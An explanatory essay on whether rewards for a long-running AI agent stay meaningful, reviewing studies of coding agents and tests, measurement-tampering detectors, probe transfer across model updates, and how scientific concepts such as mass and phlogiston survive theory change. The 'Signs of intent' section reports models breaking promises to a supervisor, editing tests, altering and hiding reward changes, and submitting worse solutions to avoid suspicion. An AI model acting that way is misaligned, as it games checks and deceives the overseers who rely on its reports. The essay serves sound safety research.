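The CO2 agent might run a month's trial of a capture plant and measure a real reduction. Over the next ten years, nearby power companies might burn more coal because they expect the agent to remove the CO2, and the trial would not reveal this even if it were run honestly with an accurate detector.

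### Ordinary mistakes

A mistaken test and a rigged one can both produce a perfect self-score, so the Breakout results don't show that any model rigged its tests. Wang and Qi explicitly limit their study to ordinary failures and exclude agents that try to deceive.

Other studies of coding agents also describe mistakes without an obvious motive. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) gave agents series of three changes to the same software. When agents built on their own earlier code, at most 24% of the series passed all the tests throughout. In one example, an agent completed the second change correctly when it started from a human developer's code, but extended an earlier defect when it started from its own. A detector calibrated against a worn one inherits an error in much the same way.

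In real projects, agents don't seem especially likely to remove tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 sets of code changes from 391 projects. Among changes of similar size in the same project, those made with agents' help were more likely to add tests and less likely to modify or delete them. The study includes only accepted changes, so it would miss deletions that a reviewer rejected.

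Milanese and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which three coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. The agents reacted to failures, and these tests didn't fail. The CO2 agent has the same problem with a detector that reads too low, because the low reading doesn't signal a failure.

### Signs of intent

To show intent, researchers need evidence that an agent's behaviour depends on what it thinks earns a good score. Højmark and colleagues looked for this evidence in o3 by training two copies of each saved version of the model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the program that scores its work, rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

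Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

What the documents said about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents. This is much stronger evidence about motive than a high self-score, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the model wasn't maintaining its own tests.

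In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained both models on these tasks. The researchers point out that a model can learn such a trick as a narrow habit, without considering its reward, so they measured how far each model's coding style followed what it had learned about the grader's preferences. For the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the effect rose from 33 points before Redwood's training to 86 after it, which suggests that the model had learned more than a habit. For the model based on Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 points to 15.

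Concealment is another sign of intent. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that the AI company Anthropic reported from its tests of Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. They also cite tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. An audit like the one in the Breakout experiment would have to guard against such behavior.

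These cases go well beyond earlier evidence. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a model that had learned milder forms of cheating before it was given access to a copy of its own training code. It altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of them. A model without that training never tried to alter its reward in 100,000 trials. Anthropic stressed that the setup was artificial and made no claim about the models then in use.

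Teaching a model good values beforehand may not be enough to prevent cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that models still cheated after character training, which is meant to instil rules or values. After this training, the models practised on coding tasks where cheating could earn reward. The researchers then tested them on problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a cheating program could pass.

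### Detecting tampered measurements

Redwood Research had earlier tried to use a model's internal activity to detect false measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for this purpose. Each example has several measurements of whether something happened. The measurements are always right in a trusted set of simple examples, but in a larger, untrusted set they sometimes all indicate success when the real result is failure.

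One dataset turns the diamond vault thought experiment from research on eliciting latent knowledge into short computer programs. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In one example, all three measurements pass even though the program has replaced the diamond with an equally hard rock and rewritten the code that measures shine and description.

The most informative technique uses failed tampering as a clue:

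1. Train a language model to predict the measurements.
2. Collect untrusted examples in which the measurements disagree, which suggests that something interfered with some of them.
3. Train a simple classifier to separate these from the trusted examples, using the model's internal activity.
4. Apply the classifier to examples in which every measurement reports success.

Roger and colleagues scored each technique by how often it rated a real success above a false one. On the vault programs, four techniques clearly beat simple baselines. They write in the text that none came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, but their summary table describes all four as coming close. On a dataset of stories about AI systems with profit targets, looking for signs of failed tampering worked best but was far from perfect. The same technique also beat the baselines on a dataset of edited texts.

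The dataset most like agents' own tests contained wrong programs that passed every test. The techniques did worst on this dataset, and none performed nearly as well as the classifier trained on the true answers. The models had trouble predicting the test results, which Roger and colleagues consider the main reason for the poor performance. Failed attempts in this dataset also left no strong evidence of tampering.

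The researchers themselves wrote the false successes into the data, so the experiment didn't test an AI system that was trying to avoid detection. In an online discussion of the work, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, they say the classifier's ability to catch successful tampering "sometimes generalizes".

Later researchers have used more realistic data and looked for other signs of tampering. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) collects records of AI agents behaving in ways that could undermine evaluations, sometimes without being prompted to. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also starts from trusted examples, but checks whether a new output depends on the same internal workings of the model as those examples do.

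In a CO2 network, a clumsy attempt to lower the readings might make some detectors disagree with the rest, and Redwood's classifier uses that kind of clue. Drift shared by every detector would not cause such disagreement. The classifier's trusted examples would also have to come from the first years, while people could still check the readings. By year twenty, accurate readings from new detectors might differ from those examples as much as false readings do.

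## Whether concepts survive a change of world model

Examples that people labelled in year one can guide the CO2 agent in year twenty only if its later model still contains the concept behind the labels. Utility rebinding and rewards tied to natural latents both depend on this. Nobody has watched an AI system keep a concept for decades. But scientists have often replaced their theories while keeping the old words, and researchers can now compare the concepts inside an AI model with those inside its successor.

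### Mass

Newton held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for every observer. In Einstein's physics no single quantity does both. Rest mass is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass gives the momentum when multiplied by velocity, but it grows with speed:

relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

where *v* is the body's speed and *c* the speed of light. The philosopher Hartry Field, in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), concluded that there is no fact about which of the two Newton's word referred to. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the word partially referred to both.

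Suppose the governments had written the CO2 agent's reward in Newton's terms, with a payment for each kilogram of CO2 captured. After Einstein, "kilogram" could refer to rest mass or relativistic mass. For CO2 in a tank moving as fast as a satellite in low orbit, the two differ by less than one part in a billion. To earn an extra 1% by speeding up the gas, the agent would have to move it at 14% of the speed of light, which takes at least 250 gigawatt-hours per kilogram. Capturing more CO2 takes far less energy, so the ambiguity does no harm. It would matter for an agent that had a particle accelerator and was rewarded for the mass of its protons, because a proton's relativistic mass in the Large Hadron Collider reaches about 7,000 times its rest mass.

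Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, explains why a word can keep its referent through a change of theory. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 52 grams, there are ten coins, because the number of coins must be whole. Likewise, a somewhat mistaken theory can still pick out the right thing if there is no other close candidate. The historian Thomas Kuhn thought that "earth" changed its meaning when Copernicus said the earth moved. Norton thinks a realist about science will reply that both sides meant the thing under their feet.

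Norton compares the two theories of mass only at low speeds, where both give the Moon the same mass. This comparison is enough for scientists who want to understand their predecessors. But an agent that maximizes a reward may seek out conditions where the candidate theories differ, so for a reward it also matters how easily the agent can reach those conditions.

### Phlogiston

Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. The gas was oxygen, and phlogiston doesn't exist.

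The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that a term from a discarded theory can refer to something real in some uses and to nothing in others. "Dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen when Priestley described breathing the new gas, but to nothing when a chemist used it to mean whatever is left after phlogiston leaves the air. Kitcher (1982) calls the range of ways in which speakers fix a term's reference its "reference potential", and applies the idea to the word "gene".

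Suppose a mine owner in 1775 sets an agent to keep the air underground fit to breathe. If the owner rewards the agent for each litre of dephlogisticated air, defined as the same gas as Priestley's sample, the agent will still be rewarded for oxygen after phlogiston theory is abandoned, as the owner intended. If the reward is instead minus the amount of phlogiston in the air, the agent will calculate that amount as zero everywhere once it learns that phlogiston doesn't exist. It will then get the highest possible reward for doing nothing, even while the miners suffocate.

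The uses are hard to sort because Priestley probably meant both things at once. Hao argues in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that a description of a term's cause can survive a change of theory if it includes the experimental conditions. The mine owner could have written "whatever makes a candle burn brightly in gas prepared this way". Hasok Chang points out in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that phlogiston itself was closely tied to practical operations. A reward based on those operations might therefore have remained partly useful.

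Philosophers still disagree about what "phlogiston" referred to. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) concludes that phlogiston theory got some causes right and that some of its central terms can count as referring. Lewowicz's *The Purloined Referent* (2009) argues that phlogiston was "fire matter", which Antoine Lavoisier kept in his new chemistry under the name caloric. An agent that took this view would have moved its reward to caloric, which physicists abandoned in the following century.

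### Planet

In August 2006 members of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) voted to adopt a definition of a planet. As the IAU states it, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough gravity to make itself nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last test, so it became a "dwarf planet". An earlier draft would have counted Pluto, its moon Charon, the asteroid Ceres and a newly found body called 2003 UB313 as planets, according to Schilling in *Planets and Dwarf Planets*. Mike Brown, whose team had found 2003 UB313, said in *Pluto Demoted* that his discovery no longer counted as a planet.

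An agent rewarded with one point for each of the Sun's planets that a spacecraft visits could have earned nine points before the International Astronomical Union's 2006 vote and eight after it. The draft definition would have raised the maximum to twelve. NASA's New Horizons probe was already on its way to Pluto, and an agent in charge of it would have lost the point for that visit. Pluto itself went on orbiting the Sun as before, as the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006) told teachers.

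The agent could not have predicted the vote from any measurement of Pluto. A reward based on whatever definition is current would also give it a stake in the outcome, much as a reward based on the current CO2 scale gives an agent a stake in the laboratory's revisions. That stake would continue after the vote, because IAU (2006) planned a further process for classifying borderline objects. The agent could in principle even regain the point it lost for Pluto by clearing other bodies out of Pluto's orbit.

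### Do different AI models share concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different minds will learn much the same concepts. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared picture of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text.

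*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeats the original test, which used 1,024 captioned images. For each image, the test finds the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to the image's own caption according to a language model. It then counts how many of those captions belong to the ten similar images. With one typical pair of models, an average of 1.35 out of ten matched, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The overlap tended to be larger with more capable language models.

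In a collection that small, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.08 out of ten. Given a photo of a car, for example, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared between 3.5 and 6.2 items out of ten in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models also held steady when each list of neighbours covered 1% of the collection. The models therefore agree on broad categories but organize the details differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that the newest language models no longer follow the upward trend when their ability is measured by reasoning tests.

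The test also covers only part of the hypothesis. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the original theory implies agreement about distances, which a count of shared neighbours doesn't measure.

Other critics found that the size of the models can inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score. Wider networks can also score higher by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, and recording how high the scores still go. If *t* is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, then

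corrected score = (observed score − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

with negative results set to zero. One common measure, which compares the overall layout of two representations, had a correlation of 0.86 with language models' capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the shared-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

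*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion is too narrow. It joins all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total link length, then counts the links that two models share. This agreement extends across the whole collection, yet it also generally rises with capability. The trend faded as the comparison required link lengths to match more closely.

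This gives designers more reason to base rewards on broad categories than on fine differences of degree. Two models may both group diamonds together but differ in how close they place a flawed or synthetic stone to the rest.

### Probes that outlive their model

Matching concepts between an agent's old world model and its updated one is easier than matching them between a vision model and a language model, since the new version is usually built from the old one. Researchers test this case with probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's internal activity, usually by measuring the activity along one direction. If a probe trained on the old model still works on the new one, the concept has stayed roughly where it was.

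In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four language models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. Each probe's score was its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 on the original models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

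A concept can carry over intact from one model to the next and still be only a proxy for the concept its designers wanted. On a separate set of requests that only sounded harmful, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% in the original models and 38–68% in the successors trained to imitate a reasoning model.

Other updates do more damage. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) counted how often a probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05. Storing a model's numbers less precisely caused such a drop in 1–3% of cases, and further training did so in 43–54%. The rate also depended on the concept. Across all updates, it was 57% for probes for private information and 8% for probes that separated requests a model should refuse from safe ones. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. In a further test, realigning the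 new model's activity with that of the old model repaired all 111 failed cases without new labels.

Changes caused by reinforcement learning may be harder to repair. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through training with a coding reward. The score of an unchanged probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The score of probes refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so nearly half of the loss remained after refitting. This is a single training run, but the CO2 agent would also learn by reinforcement.

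How designers define and place a probe also affects how long it keeps working. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that describe each input by its similarity to a set of example inputs, much as "gold" can be defined by a sample instead of a description. In one small model, these probes lost less than 5 points on average under every update tested and did much better than standard probes. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship carried over well at the points where a model reads the text, but less well where it forms its answer. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one type of probe, trained early to predict a model's success on tasks, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the end of the model's training, while another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

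Researchers can also move concepts between unrelated models by first fitting a map from one model's activity to the other's. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this for truthfulness and sentiment in three families of language model. The moved probes kept 81–91% of their advantage over guessing. Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activity to change what the model does, lost more in the move than probing did in 11 of the 12 pairings, though nine pairings were inconclusive by the paper's own criteria. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that moved directions for making a model answer in a particular language worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

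None of these experiments rewarded the model for fooling the probe. If the CO2 agent's reward came from a probe for "clean air", training would favour any internal change that raised the probe's output, including changes that had nothing to do with the air. Good transfer between models that weren't trained on the probe's output is therefore weak evidence that the probe would stay accurate when used as a reward.

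### What a finite set of labels can fix

The probes in these experiments could be scored because people had labelled the test cases. A reward also has to cover cases that nobody has labelled, and according to one argument, no finite set of examples can settle those cases unless the learner already shares people's values.

Suppose a method takes examples that people can label and produces a classifier that never gives a false positive and correctly identifies at least one positive case outside the examples. Its designers can add the new cases to the examples and run the method again. If each round succeeds, the classifier will eventually label every case correctly, including cases that would have led people to revise their concepts.

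If a surgical robot replaced a dog with its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, the new dog would look healthy but starve, because its body couldn't use ordinary food. But a mirrored diamond would be as good as the original. Moving or turning a dog is harmless, and someone who has never heard of left- and right-handed molecules could label a thousand healthy dogs without indicating that mirroring is different. The difference depends on what people want from dogs, which the labels don't record. Even a classifier that only had to stop at such cases would need information about which changes matter to people.

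The iteration is fairly rigorous, but the claim that its result is impossible is informal, and nobody has shown that the rounds would continue indefinitely. Critics reply that a concept need not be defined everywhere. If someone takes a diamond apart and reassembles it, the classifier can answer "unclear", and an agent can choose a plan that leaves the diamond alone. Many cases fall between the labelled and the unclear ones. They have a definite answer that people can't see, as when a screen in front of the camera hides a theft. Extending a concept to these cases may need much less knowledge of human values than extending it to the unclear ones.

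This reply seems right about the diamond but is less convincing about the dog, because the person labelling the examples would have called the mirrored dog healthy without hesitation. An agent could treat a case as unclear whenever the case changes a feature that was constant in all the examples, such as the handedness of molecules. But almost any new plan changes some such feature, so the agent would need some idea of what people care about to decide which changes to ignore.

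The CO2 agent can avoid the unclear cases at first by building capture plants and never releasing dust. But if a private company releases the dust in year thirty, every plan leads to a world with bound CO2 in the air, and the agent has to act on some view of whether that CO2 counts.

### Which concepts have lasted

The concepts with the best record refer to something that exists whatever people believe about it, and have no close alternative meaning under the conditions where people use the word. Mass has lasted in this way at everyday speeds, and a sample of oxygen was still a sample of oxygen after a revolution in chemistry. A reward can fail badly if it refers to something that exists only according to a theory, as phlogiston did. "Planet" is fragile because people chose where to draw the category's boundary and could redraw it, even though the objects were real and well understood.

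The evidence from AI covers a much shorter period. Broad categories carry over even between models that learn from different kinds of data. Narrower concepts often survive one or two updates of the same model, and more if someone realigns the probe, but further training can disturb them within a single update.

The concentrations of free CO2 and total CO2 are both lasting concepts. The governments' phrase "CO2 in the atmosphere" covers both, as Newton's "mass" covered two quantities. A cheap dust is enough to make the two concentrations differ, whereas the two masses differ noticeably only at speeds near that of light.
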